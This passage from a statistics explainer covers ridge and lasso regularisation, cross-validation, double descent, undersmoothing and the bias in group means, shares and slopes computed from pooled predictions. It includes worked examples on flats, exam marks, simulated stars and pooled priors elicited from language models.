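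Hoerl and Kennard proved that some λ above 0 always gives a lower total error in the coefficients than least squares. Any λ below σ² divided by the largest squared coefficient achieves this, but that limit depends on the unknown coefficients. Jensen and Ramirez (2008), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, object that errors in the method's foundations persist and that a proposed λ need not improve on least squares. Hoerl and Kennard's guarantee is thus weaker than the James–Stein one, which holds for a rule that anyone can compute. Casella (1980), in *Minimax Ridge Regression Estimation*, describes special ridge estimators that beat least squares for all coefficients, but their form is unwieldy.

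Smaller errors in the coefficients also do not always lead to better predictions. The textbook chapter fits ridge to 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. For total cholesterol, least squares gives a coefficient of −792 with a standard error of 416, and ridge gives −84 with a standard error of 44. The coefficient for LDL cholesterol changes from strongly positive to slightly negative. But the chapter reports that the added bias nearly cancels the benefit of lower variance in predicting how the disease progresses. The data cannot separate the effects of measurements that usually move together very well, and the resulting errors hardly affect predictions for patients whose measurements also move together.

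These results are compatible with the *Gauss–Markov theorem*. For a linear model with uncorrelated errors of equal variance, the theorem states that least squares has the lowest variance among estimators that are unbiased and linear in the outcomes. It does not apply to ridge with a fixed λ, which is linear but biased, or to the James–Stein estimator, which is neither linear nor unbiased.

Least squares has the advantage that its error stays the same however large the coefficients are. Hoerl and Kennard cite the statistician George Barnard for this defence, and concede that using ridge assumes some limit on the coefficients. They thought the assumption harmless in practice, since physical and chemical processes do not have infinite coefficients.

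### Other penalties, and the penalty as a prior

The *lasso* penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients instead of their squares. With one standardised feature it minimises (b − z)² + λ|b|, which moves the least-squares coefficient z toward 0 by λ/2, stopping if it reaches 0. With λ = 0.4, least-squares coefficients of 3, 0.5 and 0.1 become 2.8, 0.3 and 0. Ridge with the same λ divides each by 1.4, giving 2.14, 0.36 and 0.07. The lasso drops weak features and shrinks strong ones less than ridge does.

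Many fitting procedures regularise without an explicit penalty. Software often fits a model by starting with all coefficients at 0 and repeatedly taking small steps that lower the training error. *Early stopping* ends this process before the coefficients reach their least-squares values. In the direction with d² = 4, a step size of 0.05 closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the least-squares value each time. After three steps the coefficient has covered 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of the distance, almost the same as the 50 per cent that ridge gives with λ = 4. Directions with a larger d² converge faster, so stopping early mostly shrinks the poorly measured ones, as ridge does. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows that *dropout*, a neural-network technique that switches off a random subset of units at each training step, also reduces to ridge in linear regression with standardised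 features.

The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the analyst believes, before seeing any data, that the coefficients are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If the noise in the data is normal, the mean of the coefficients under the analyst's updated beliefs is exactly the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ². This is the best λ from before, with the unknown β² replaced by its average over the prior. The lasso corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at 0 and long tails, under which most coefficients are tiny and a few are large. Its solution is the most probable set of coefficients given the data, not their average.

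If the prior is right, ridge has the lowest possible risk averaged over the prior distribution of the coefficients, though it is still biased for any particular set of coefficients. An analyst can also use a penalty without believing in the prior and judge it only by how well it predicts, which is how most people choose λ.

### Cross-validation

Minimising training error cannot be used to choose λ, because that error is always lowest at λ = 0, where the fit is least squares. According to the course notes *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors*, the average squared error on the training sample is lower than the average on new outcomes at the same features by 2σ²/n times the model's effective degrees of freedom, where n is the number of cases. In ridge regression, each direction contributes its shrinkage factor to the degrees of freedom, so the direction in the table counts as 1 without a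 penalty and as one half at λ = 4. One way to choose λ is to estimate σ², add this correction to the training error, and minimise the sum. *Cross-validation* avoids the need for a formula by measuring error on cases that were not used in the fit.

For example, suppose three flats in a street sold for €40,000, €10,000 and €10,000 more than the city average. The agent wants to predict the premium on the next flat by multiplying the average past premium by 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To choose the multiplier, the agent predicts each sale's premium from the other two. The other two premiums average €10,000 when the €40,000 sale is left out, and €25,000 when either of the €10,000 sales is left out. With a multiplier of 1, the three errors are 30, 15 and 15 in thousands of euros, and their squares average 450. The averages for 0, 1/3 and 2/3 are 600, 450 and 400. The agent therefore chooses 2/3, which gives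 the smallest average squared error, and multiplies it by the average premium of all three sales, €20,000, to predict a premium of about €13,300 for the next flat.

Setting cases aside one at a time is called *leave-one-out* cross-validation. With larger samples, analysts usually divide the cases at random into five or ten groups, called folds, and set aside one fold at a time. For every candidate λ, they fit the model on the other folds and record its errors on the fold set aside. They average the squared errors over all the cases, pick the λ with the lowest average, and refit on the full sample. They also have to repeat any other step that uses the outcomes, such as selecting features, inside each round, because otherwise the held-out cases will already have influenced the model. Three sales are too few to give a reliable λ, and even in much larger samples the chosen λ changes somewhat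 with the sample and the division into folds.

Leave-one-out errors for ridge regression can be computed without refitting the model. A case's leave-one-out error is its ordinary error divided by 1 − h, where h is the weight of the case's own outcome in its fitted value. Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, proposed a variant that uses the average h for every case. Hastie tried leave-one-out on simulated data with 100 cases and 54 features, where the least-squares coefficients were unbiased but highly variable, and found that it picked a reasonable λ. The James–Stein multiplier, which shrinks well-measured and badly measured directions by the same factor, did less well on the same data.

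Cross-validation estimates the expected squared error on a single new case. It squares each error before averaging, so the sign disappears. Suppose one setting overprices four held-out flats by €10,000 each, while another overprices two of them by €12,000 each and underprices the other two by the same amount. With errors in thousands of euros, the mean squared errors are 100 and 144, so cross-validation selects the first setting. But the first setting overestimates the total value of the four flats by €40,000, while the second gets the total exactly right.

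In the street example, the tuned rule gives each flat a premium of €13,300, or about €40,000 for the three, but together they sold for €60,000 above average. If it does the same on every street in an expensive district, it underestimates the district's total. Population figures like this one generally need weaker regularisation than cross-validation selects, however many folds it uses, because its score measures errors on individual cases, not the error of their sum.

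### Very large models and the second descent

Textbooks often draw the trade-off as a U-shaped curve. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls because its bias falls, then rises because its variance grows. Modern neural networks do not seem to follow this curve. Many have enough parameters to fit their training data exactly, yet still predict better when made larger, which has led to claims that the trade-off is obsolete.

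In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues proposed a longer curve, known as *double descent*. As the model grows, error falls, rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit every training case (the *interpolation threshold*), and then falls again. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises exact formulas showing the same shape in linear regression, so it does not require neural networks.

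Suppose there are 100 training cases and 400 independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. The features explain 5 of the outcome's 6 units of variance, and the rest is noise. Models of different sizes use the first 10 features, the first 50, and so on. Past 100 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and "least squares" here means the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In one version of the problem, the first 10 features explain 4 of those 5 units, and in the other, all 400 matter equally. The table gives the risk on new cases, calculated from a large-sample formula, for least squares and for ridge with the best λ at each size.

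| Features used | Ten strong features: least squares | Ten strong features: tuned ridge | Equal features: least squares | Equal features: tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| 90 | 19.7 | 3.6 | 53.6 | 5.8 |
| 110 | 21.5 | 3.9 | 56.1 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Both least-squares columns peak near 100 features, where the model has just enough freedom to fit all 100 cases. The cause is the same as with floor area and rooms. With 90 features, the data hardly vary along some combination of them. The smallest d² is typically about 0.3, so the variance in that direction, σ²/d², is very large. Adding features beyond 100 makes the cases less alike, and by 400 features the smallest nonzero d² is about 100.

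In every row, the risk is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. With equal features and a model of 90 features, the risk of 53.6 consists of 1 of noise, 3.9 of squared bias and 48.8 of variance. With 400 features, it consists of 1 of noise, 2.8 of squared bias and 1.3 of variance. The larger model has both lower squared bias and lower variance, which is consistent with the decomposition because it doesn't specify how variance changes with model size.

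Whether the U-shaped curve appears depends on the problem. When ten features carry most of the signal, a model using only those ten predicts far better than any larger one, and the second descent never brings the risk close to that model's. When all the features matter equally, every small model predicts poorly and the largest has the lowest risk.

The ridge columns have no peak. The variance in any direction is σ²d²/(d² + λ)², which never exceeds σ²/(4λ), so a direction with tiny d² does little harm. In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues proved, for linear models with independent features of equal variance, that the risk of ridge with the best λ never rises as the sample grows. They proved the same for growing model size when each model uses random mixtures of the features. The column with ten strong features rises because its small model contains exactly the right features, which a random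 mixture would not. They also found that tuned penalties could reduce or remove the peak in neural networks. The peak therefore comes largely from too little regularisation.

Ramchandran and Mukherjee examine whether it helps to divide the training data into its natural groups, fit a model to each and average their predictions. They assume that the groups differ in their features but share the same true coefficients. When those coefficients are random, one well-tuned ridge model fitted to all the data always predicts better than the average of separately tuned ridge models. Without a penalty, averaging is better only when the single model is at the interpolation threshold, where it has as many features as cases. With 100 features and 100 cases, for example, splitting the cases in half gives each model twice as many features as cases. This is well past the peak in error, and choosing the smallest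 coefficients that fit the data makes the predictions more stable.

Choosing the smallest coefficients that reproduce every training outcome exactly is still a form of regularisation. In the worked case with 400 features, each fitted coefficient averages a quarter of its true value over repeated training samples. The model's predictions for new cases therefore lie, on average, three quarters of the way from the regression function to the overall mean.

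## Averaging many predictions: overall and group means

A city tax office can estimate the average price of the flats in a district by applying the agent's rule to every flat and averaging the results. This is a *naive pooled estimate*, because it treats the predictions as if they were sale prices. Bias, variance and noise all contribute to its error, as they do for a single flat, but adding more flats reduces only some of these contributions.

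### The error of an average

Suppose the district has M flats, and flat i has features x_i, prediction g(x_i) and sale price Y_i. The error for that flat splits into three parts:

g(x_i) − Y_i = [ḡ(x_i) − f(x_i)] + [g(x_i) − ḡ(x_i)] + [f(x_i) − Y_i].

The first bracket is the estimator bias, the second is the effect of the particular training sample the agent happened to have, and the third is noise. The error of the average price is the average of all these errors, so each bracket can be averaged over the flats separately. The average bias is a fixed number. The other two averages are random with mean 0, and they are independent because none of the flats was in the training sample. The cross terms therefore vanish, as they did for one flat, and

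expected squared error of the average = (average bias)² + shared variance + σ²/M.

Here σ² is the average noise variance. Sale prices scatter independently around f, so the noise in their average has variance σ²/M. The *shared variance* is the variance of the average prediction over training samples. (If the M flats are a random sample and the office wants the mean of the whole market, the last term becomes the variance of the predictions from flat to flat, divided by M, and the rest of the formula keeps its shape.)

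The bias term is the square of the average bias across flats, so a rule that prices half the flats €10,000 too high and the other half €10,000 too low has no bias overall. If it prices them all €10,000 too low, the average prediction is also €10,000 too low, however many flats there are.

Hogg and Villar say that when predictions are pooled, errors due to variance average out while errors due to bias stay fixed. This is true when each estimate comes from its own independent data, but only partly true when one trained model makes all the predictions, because they all depend on the same training sample.

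In the exam example, suppose a researcher knows the true ability of 100 students, fits a least-squares line to their marks, and uses the line to estimate the average ability of 100,000 other students. For a typical student, the choice of training sample adds a variance of about 0.01 to the prediction. Half of this comes from error in the line's height, which shifts every prediction by the same amount. The other half comes from error in its slope, which shifts predictions for students with high and low marks in opposite directions and so cancels in the average. The shared variance is therefore about 0.005, while the last term is 0.5/100,000, or 0.000005.

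Software that treats the 100,000 predictions as data reports a standard error of about 0.002. The correct standard error is about 0.07, or 32 times as large, so a 95 per cent interval based on the reported one contains the true average only about 5 per cent of the time. Only the stated precision is wrong. The rule has no estimator bias, and pooling improved the estimate, since the 100 known abilities alone would give a standard error of 0.1.

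Maps made from satellite images have a milder form of the same problem. Wadoux and Heuvelink (2025), in *Scientists yet to consider spatial correlation in assessing uncertainty of spatial averages*, use dice to show how averaging reduces uncertainty. A single roll lands on 3 or 4 a third of the time, but the average of 100 rolls has a 99.7 per cent chance of lying between 3 and 4. Unlike dice rolls, map errors at neighbouring places are not independent. They simulated 1,000 maps of errors correlated over distances of around 10 kilometres, then shuffled the same errors to remove the correlation. Averaging over squares of 129,600 square kilometres instead of 100 cut the variance of the average error by 99.9 per cent for the shuffled errors and by 91.6 per cent for the correlated ones.

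*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for making such maps, attributes the correlation between errors to biases of the model, errors in its inputs and gaps in its training data, which affect nearby places alike. Errors that are correlated only over short distances cancel if the region is large enough. An error in the overall level of the model's predictions remains however large the region is, but it can cancel in a comparison. According to the guidelines, if the same model maps a forest in two years, part of its error is the same both times and drops out of the difference, unless the sensor or the model version has changed.

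### A hundred cases with the same true value

The effect of bias is easiest to see without a training sample. Suppose a laboratory measures M quantities once each, all with a true value of 1 and a measurement variance of 1, and multiplies every measurement by c = 0.5. For one quantity this is the best possible multiplier, and it halves the risk from 1 to 0.5. For the average, the bias is still −0.5, the shared variance is zero and the case-level variance is 0.25/M. The risk is therefore

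0.25 + 0.25/M,

compared with 1/M for the average of the raw measurements. The two are equal when 0.25 = 0.75/M, which gives M = 3.

| M | Risk of the average, c = 0.5 | Risk of the average, raw | Best c for the average | Risk at the best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
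| 1,000 | 0.2503 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

With 100 quantities, halving the measurements makes the risk of their average about 25 times higher than leaving them alone. The halved measurements average about 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, so the true average is ten standard errors away. With 10,000 quantities, it would be 100 standard errors away. Milder shrinkage causes the same problem once there are enough quantities. At c = 0.9, the shrunk average has lower risk than the unshrunk one for fewer than 19 quantities and higher risk for more.

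The best multiplier for the average is m²/(m² + v/M), the formula for a single measurement with the variance v replaced by v/M. Here it is M/(M + 1), or 0.990 for 100 quantities, which barely improves on the raw average.

Hogg and Villar make the same point in Bayesian terms, treating shrinkage as a prior belief that the value is probably near 0. If all 100 measurements are assumed to share one true value, with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, Bayes's rule applies the prior once and gives an estimate of 100/101 of the average measurement. Shrinking each measurement before averaging applies the prior 100 times. Hogg and Villar therefore say that analysts should combine data before applying the prior. They add that most regression methods give only the shrunken result, with the training sample acting as the prior.

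### Undersmoothing

Regularising a model less than cross-validation recommends, because the target is an average and not a single case, is what statisticians call *undersmoothing*.

Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2013), for example, fit a flexible version of ridge regression to datasets too large for one computer in *Divide and Conquer Kernel Ridge Regression*. They divide the N cases at random into m equal subsets, fit a model to each, and average the m models. The best penalty for each model's own predictions would be one suited to its N/m cases, but Zhang and colleagues prove that each model should use the penalty suited to all N cases. Each model is then under-regularised, with a small bias and a large variance, and averaging reduces the variance. If m is not too large, the averaged model reaches the best rate of error that any method could achieve with all N cases.

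The ridge coefficient from the earlier table, where d² = 4, σ² = 1, β = 0.5 and the best λ was 4, illustrates this. Suppose an analyst averages ten such estimates, each from a different subset.

| λ in each subset | Risk of one estimate | Squared bias | Variance of the average | Risk of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0063 | 0.069 |
| 0.4 | 0.209 | 0.0021 | 0.0207 | 0.023 |

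With λ = 0.4, each estimate is considerably worse than it could be, but their average is three times better. The average is exactly as good as a single ridge fit to all the data with λ = 4.

Zhang and colleagues average many models, whereas the tax office averages one model's predictions for many flats, so the argument for undersmoothing is slightly different. With nearest-neighbour prediction, the erratic prices at k = 1 do less harm to a district average because the predictions for different flats come from different sales, and much of the noise cancels. The bias at k = 10 does not cancel if the district is the most expensive in the city, because similar sales from cheaper streets nearby make nearly every predicted price too low. Reducing k usually increases the variance that remains in the average much less than the variance of a single prediction, so the best k is smaller for the average.

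Choosing how far to loosen the penalty is hard because the score from held-out cases no longer helps. *Nonparametric inverse probability weighted estimators based on the highly adaptive lasso* (2020) gives a recipe for population averages when some outcomes are missing and each observed case is weighted by one over its probability of being observed. The analyst first fits the model for those probabilities with the penalty that cross-validation selects, then weakens the penalty step by step until the fit meets a criterion for the population average rather than for the predictions. *Efficient Estimation of Pathwise Differentiable Target Parameters* (2019) supplies theory for the same kind of lasso. If the penalty is loose enough to let in terms that only a few cases support, a population figure computed from the fitted function is as precise in large samples as any regular method can make it.

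Less smoothing does not always improve a population estimate, though. *Nuisance Function Tuning and Sample Splitting* (2022) studies population figures estimated from two fitted functions. Depending on how smooth the two true functions are, one estimator reaches its best convergence rate when the analyst undersmooths one of them. Another requires undersmoothing one function and smoothing the other more than is best for prediction.

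Undersmoothing also removes only the bias that regularisation causes. In the exam example, the rule X/2 is the regression function itself, so there is no penalty to loosen, but its predictions are still attenuated. How this attenuation affects a pooled estimate depends on which students the estimate includes.

### Overall means and group means

In the laboratory example, the estimates shrank toward 0, a value unrelated to the quantities measured. If they shrink toward their own average instead, the low estimates rise by as much in total as the high ones fall, so the average stays the same. Similarly, ridge regression with an unpenalised intercept gives predictions for the training sample that have the same mean as the outcomes. For new cases from the same population, the overall mean is right apart from the shared variance.

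This repair does not extend to groups within the population. If μ is the overall mean, μ_g the mean of a group, and each estimate keeps a share c of its distance from μ, then the estimates for the group average

μ + c(μ_g − μ).

The error is (c − 1)(μ_g − μ), so it is largest for the groups furthest from the overall mean.

Suppose the students in the exam example come from two equally large schools, with average abilities of 0.6 and −0.6. Within each school ability has a variance of 0.64, so the variance over all students is still 1. Halving the marks gives predictions that average 0.3 in the stronger school and −0.3 in the weaker one. The overall average is correctly 0, but the gap between the schools is 0.6 instead of 1.2. With 100 students from each school, the average prediction for the stronger school has a risk of about 0.094, roughly six times the 0.016 for the average raw mark, even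 though halving the marks gives better predictions for individual students. The average prediction has a naive standard error of 0.064, so the school's true average is typically nearly five standard errors above it.

If the researcher had wanted school averages from the start, averaging the marks first and then shrinking the averages would have been better. The noise in an average of 100 marks is small compared with the difference between the schools, so the best multiplier is about 0.96, not 0.5.

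Another solution is to include the school as a feature. The best rule for a student in the stronger school is then about

0.6 + 0.39 × (mark − 0.6).

It shrinks each mark more than before, because ability varies less within a school than across both schools. But it shrinks toward the school's average, so the school's predictions average 0.6. The risk for individual students also falls, from 0.5 to 0.39.

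### Calibration within groups

A predictor is *calibrated* if, for every value p, the cases given the prediction p have outcomes that average p. If it is also calibrated within a group, the group's average prediction equals its average outcome, apart from sampling error.

Predictions that are calibrated over the whole population can still be biased within groups. For students with a mark of 0, halving the mark predicts an ability of 0, which is their average ability across both schools. But their average is 0.37 in the stronger school and −0.37 in the weaker one. No rule based only on the mark can be calibrated in both schools, because it must give all these students the same prediction.

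*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration*, which is calibration in many groups at once, as a standard of fairness. In the paper's example, an event is certain for one half of a population and impossible for the other. A predictor that gives everybody a probability of one half is calibrated for the whole population but badly wrong for each half. A multicalibrated predictor must be calibrated, up to a small tolerance, in every group on a list fixed in advance, and the groups may overlap. An analyst can start from any predictor, look for a group and a level of prediction where the average error is too large, shift those predictions, and repeat. This requires enough labelled cases in each group to measure the error.

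Estimating a group mean does not require full multicalibration. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes a weaker property, *multiaccuracy*, which requires only that the average error be close to zero in each group. The raw mark has this property in both schools, although it is calibrated in neither. With multicalibration, group means also stay correct when the analyst first selects cases by their prediction, for instance only the students of one school with a prediction above 1.

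Neither property applies to a group that is not on the list. Researchers often want to group by a variable they deliberately left out of the model so that the predictions can serve as independent evidence about it.

### Simulated stars

Hogg and Villar simulated this situation with an example from astronomy. Each simulated star has a *guiding radius* r between 0 and 14, which represents the size of its orbit around the centre of the galaxy. Its age comes from a normal distribution with mean 14 − r and standard deviation 2, and the simulation discards stars with ages outside the range 0 to 14. Stars near the centre are therefore mostly old, and stars far out are mostly young.

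The features are 110 numbers that look a little like a star's spectrum. They depend weakly on age and much more strongly on 14 other hidden properties. The simulation clips each number to lie between 0 and 1 and adds noise. The label is a measured age, which equals the true age plus an error with a standard deviation of 1.

Hogg and Villar trained a neural network with layers of 64, 32 and 16 units on 4,096 labelled stars, using the 110 numbers but not r. They checked it on 2,048 further stars and then used it to predict the ages of 100,000 unlabelled stars. All three sets came from the same process, so the new stars did not differ systematically from the training stars.

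The check looked good because the measured ages of the 2,048 stars, plotted against the predictions, followed a line with slope 1 and intercept 0, though with a lot of scatter. Hogg and Villar then grouped the 100,000 stars by r and averaged the predicted ages in each group. Near both ends of the range of r, the averages missed the true relation between age and radius by about 30 standard errors. The measured ages of the 4,096 training stars, grouped in the same way, agreed with the true relation. Hogg and Villar conclude that the larger sample made the answer worse, and that a researcher with this question should use only the training set.

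The cause is the same as in the example of the two schools. The predictions recover only part of the information about age, so they are attenuated toward the average age of all the training stars. The prediction for a star with a small r should be shrunk toward the average for other stars with a small r, but the network had no access to r. It therefore predicts ages that are too low for the inner stars and too high for the outer ones, which makes the relation too flat. The validation check could not have revealed this because it amounts to regressing true values on predictions, which hides attenuation here as it did in the exam example. Hogg and Villar stress that the training set is a correct prior for the new stars, but it is correct only for the population as a whole, not for the stars at each radius.

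They accept that their features contain little information about age, but say this is common in work with stellar spectra. Their formula for generating the features suggests that they contain more information about age than the network found. Roughly a third of the 110 numbers are not clipped for a typical star, and a rough calculation suggests that someone who knew the formula could use them to recover the age to within about half a unit on the 14-unit scale. Much of the attenuation therefore probably reflects what a small network can learn from 4,096 noisy labels and would shrink with more of them, whereas in the school example no amount of data would help.

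The figure of 30 standard errors depends on the number of stars as well as the size of the mistake. If each group is one unit of radius wide, it holds about 7,000 of the 100,000 stars. With a spread in predicted ages of about 2, the standard error is 0.024, so 30 standard errors is about 0.7 units of age. With a million stars, the same mistake would be about 95 standard errors. The roughly 290 training stars in such a group give a standard error of about 0.13.

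Adding r to the features would largely remove the bias in the group averages. But the network would then have learned the relation between age and radius from the 4,096 labelled stars, and the 100,000 predictions would mostly reproduce that relation. Having so many predictions would still make it look far more certain than the labels can justify.

Real catalogues of stars have the same fault. Ting's *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) shows that noisy features cause attenuation even when the labels are perfect and the training stars are spread evenly over the whole range. *Homogeneous Stellar Parameters from Heterogeneous Spectra with Deep Learning* (2026) describes a catalogue whose training labels were predictions from an earlier model, AstroNN. AstroNN overestimates the ages of young stars and underestimates those of old ones, and this error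 carries over to the new catalogue. Using one model for several sky surveys removes the offsets between them but not this distortion. Hogg and Villar think such errors have no general fix, since there are rarely enough labelled cases to measure them.

### Pooling answers from language models

Averaging can also fail when the many estimates are of a single quantity. Some statisticians with little data now ask a language model for a prior. They describe the problem, and the model returns a best guess and a standard deviation for each regression coefficient. Because the answers vary, they may ask K times and combine the results. One standard method, the *logarithmic pool*, adds the precisions of the answers (precision is one divided by variance), so K answers with the same stated variance give a prior with 1/K of that variance.

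Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, prove that pooling K answers from an LLM into one guess, with a stated variance that falls as 1/K, is exactly right if the answers' errors are independent. If the answers share a bias, the pooled guess converges to the true value plus that bias as K grows. The stated variance still falls as 1/K, so the probability that the pool's intervals contain the true value goes to zero. The same formula applies to an average of predictions over many cases, with cases in place of repeated answers.

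The answers do share their errors. Zou and Liu tested Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, and found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors of repeated answers, of answers to reworded prompts, and of the two models on most problems. If errors of equal size have a correlation of 0.95, averaging 20 answers lowers the expected squared error by less than 5 per cent, while the logarithmic pool divides the stated variance by 20. On a diabetes dataset, the average of 20 Gemini answers was no closer to the true coefficients than one answer, and the share of coefficients inside the pool's intervals fell from 76 to 10 per cent. On a dataset of Californian house prices built so that the true coefficients were known, that share fell from 42 per cent to zero.

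Much of the shared error on the Californian data arises because the models tend to report how the outcome varies with each feature alone, while a regression coefficient measures the effect of a feature with the others held fixed. For example, they report how price changes with the number of rooms, not how it changes with the number of rooms at a fixed floor area. This discrepancy accounts for 97 per cent of the squared error there. Telling the models to hold the other features fixed hardly changed their answers.

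Zou and Liu recommend a more cautious way of pooling, which adds the spread between the answers to their average stated variance, so that the prior does not become narrower with each repetition. They also tried a pool that allows each company's model to have its own bias. With several models, this can stop repeated questions to one of them from adding false certainty, but no method that uses only the models' answers can detect a bias they all share.

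## Spreads, shares and slopes computed from predictions

Predictions can have the right average and still misdescribe a population. An education ministry might want to know how much ability varies among students, how many students fall below some level, or how much a tutoring programme helps. In the exam example, predictions from the rule X/2 have no mean error, but a ministry that treats them as abilities will underestimate all three.

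### Spread and shares

Any outcome is the sum of its best prediction and an error, Y = f(X) + (Y − f(X)). Among cases with the same features the error averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with the prediction, and the two variances add:

variance of Y = variance of f(X) + average noise variance.

R² is the first term on the right divided by the left-hand side. The best possible predictions therefore have R² times the variance of the outcomes, and √R² times their standard deviation. With an R² of 0.81, the predictions have 90 per cent of the outcomes' standard deviation, and with an R² of 0.25 they have half.

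The students' abilities have a variance of 1, and the predictions have a variance of 0.5. Predicting 0.71X raises the variance of the predictions to 1, but it also raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.59. Unless the features completely determine the outcome, no prediction rule has both the lowest risk and the same variance as the outcome.

Suppose the ministry offers extra help to every student whose ability is below −1.645, which is 5 per cent of them. The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.71, so −1.645 is 2.33 standard deviations below their mean, and only 1 per cent of them fall below it. Using the predictions, the ministry would budget for a fifth of the students who qualify. A penalty that lowers the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce the share further, to 0.2 per cent. Raw marks overstate the share, because they vary more than abilities do, and 12 per cent of them are below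 −1.645.

The table shows how this error depends on R² and on the threshold, for normally distributed outcomes with mean 0 and variance 1.

| R² of the best predictor | Standard deviation of predictions | Share of predictions below −1.645 | Share of predictions below −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true values) | 1 | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 4.1% | 14.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.0% | 7.9% |
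| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The relative error grows as the threshold moves away from the mean. At the mean there is no error, because half of the predictions and half of the true values lie below it.

The shortfall arises even though each individual judgement is sensible. A student with a mark of −2.4 has a predicted ability of −1.2 and a 26 per cent chance of a true ability below −1.645. If the ministry has to say whether this student is below that threshold, it should say no, and it will be right about three times in four. But it gives the same answer for every such student, so the quarter who are below the threshold are left out of the total. Adding up the probabilities instead includes them, and over all students the probabilities average exactly 5 per cent.

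### Predicted outcomes

The ministry next tests its tutoring programme by giving it to 1,000 students chosen at random and comparing them with 1,000 others. Tutoring raises ability by 0.4. The ministry sees only marks, and halves each one to predict ability. The tutored students' marks are 0.4 higher on average, so their predictions are 0.2 higher, and the ministry reports half the true effect. The estimate's standard error is about 0.032, which gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 0.26. The true effect is more than six standard errors above the estimate. If the ministry had known the students' abilities, the standard error would have been larger, at 0.045, because abilities vary more than predictions do.

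The same thing happens with any variable W, whether it is a yes/no treatment or a quantity such as family income. The slope the ministry wants is θ, the covariance of Y with W divided by the variance of W. Write each prediction as

μ + k(Y − μ) + e,

where μ is the overall mean, k is the attenuation factor and e is the part of the prediction that varies among students of the same ability. Assume that W is related to the features only through the outcome, so that among students of equal ability W has nothing to do with marks. Then e is uncorrelated with W, and the covariance of the predictions with W is k times that of Y with W. Dividing by the variance of W gives a slope of kθ. A treatment effect t comes out as kt. The gap between the two schools, which halved marks cut from 1.2 to 0.6, is the same result with the school as W.

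Lee and Chen prove this for least-squares predictions, where k equals R². In their simulated datasets, the slope of predictions on outcomes ranged from 0.34 to 0.84, depending mainly on the noise, and was almost the same with 500 cases as with 200. A researcher using those predictions would estimate any true effect at between a third and five sixths of its size. Lee and Chen expect this problem in research on brain age, where scientists predict people's ages from biological measurements and then look for factors associated with a high prediction.

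The derivation also requires the average prediction to change linearly with the true value, as it does in the exam example. If the relationship is curved, the loss depends on which part of the range W affects.

A true effect of zero still gives a slope of zero, so the ministry can use predictions to test whether tutoring has any effect, but not to compare the benefit with the cost or with results from elsewhere. A second ministry whose exam has an R² of 0.8 would report an effect of 0.32 for an identical programme.

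The assumption about W often fails. If the tutors also teach exam technique, which adds 0.3 to marks and nothing to ability, the predictions rise by a further 0.15. The reported effect is then 0.35, which is close to the truth only by accident. A programme that taught only exam technique would seem to raise ability even though it did not.

At the other extreme, W may be one of the model's features. The error of the regression function is uncorrelated with every feature, so the slope of the predictions on W is correct, provided W had the same relation to the outcome in the training data. For a new programme, the training data contain no such relation, which is one reason attenuation matters to economists who evaluate aid with wealth maps made from satellite images.

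### Noisy explanatory variables

Researchers also use ability to explain other outcomes, such as salary. Suppose that salary at age 30 rises by €4,000 for each unit of ability, and that a researcher regresses salary on the exam mark. The covariance of salary with the mark is 4,000, because luck in the exam is unrelated to salary. The variance of the mark is 2, so the slope is €2,000 instead of €4,000. The fitted line is flatter because luck spreads out the marks without changing salaries.

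In general, if the true values have standard deviation r and the measurement error has standard deviation s, noise multiplies the slope by

r²/(r² + s²) = 1/(1 + (s/r)²).

Ting gives this attenuation factor for predictions from a single noisy feature. With it, the slope loses about 1, 10 and 50 per cent at signal-to-noise ratios (r/s) of 10, 3 and 1 respectively. Errors in the salaries scatter the points vertically and make the slope less certain, but they do not change its average.

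As with attenuated predictions, neither a larger sample nor a more flexible model helps. Ting also varied the strength of the penalty on a neural network's weights, and the attenuation did not change. Weakening the penalty cannot restore the true slope because the outcome's relation to the noisy feature is flatter than its relation to the true feature, though a heavy enough penalty would flatten the predictions further. Ting's remedy, LatentNN, estimates the true inputs along with the network's parameters.

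The coefficient shrinks more when the relation is curved than when it is linear. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, Ting calculates that at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the coefficient shrinks by about 4 per cent if the outcome depends on the square of the feature and by nearly 8 per cent if it depends on the cube.

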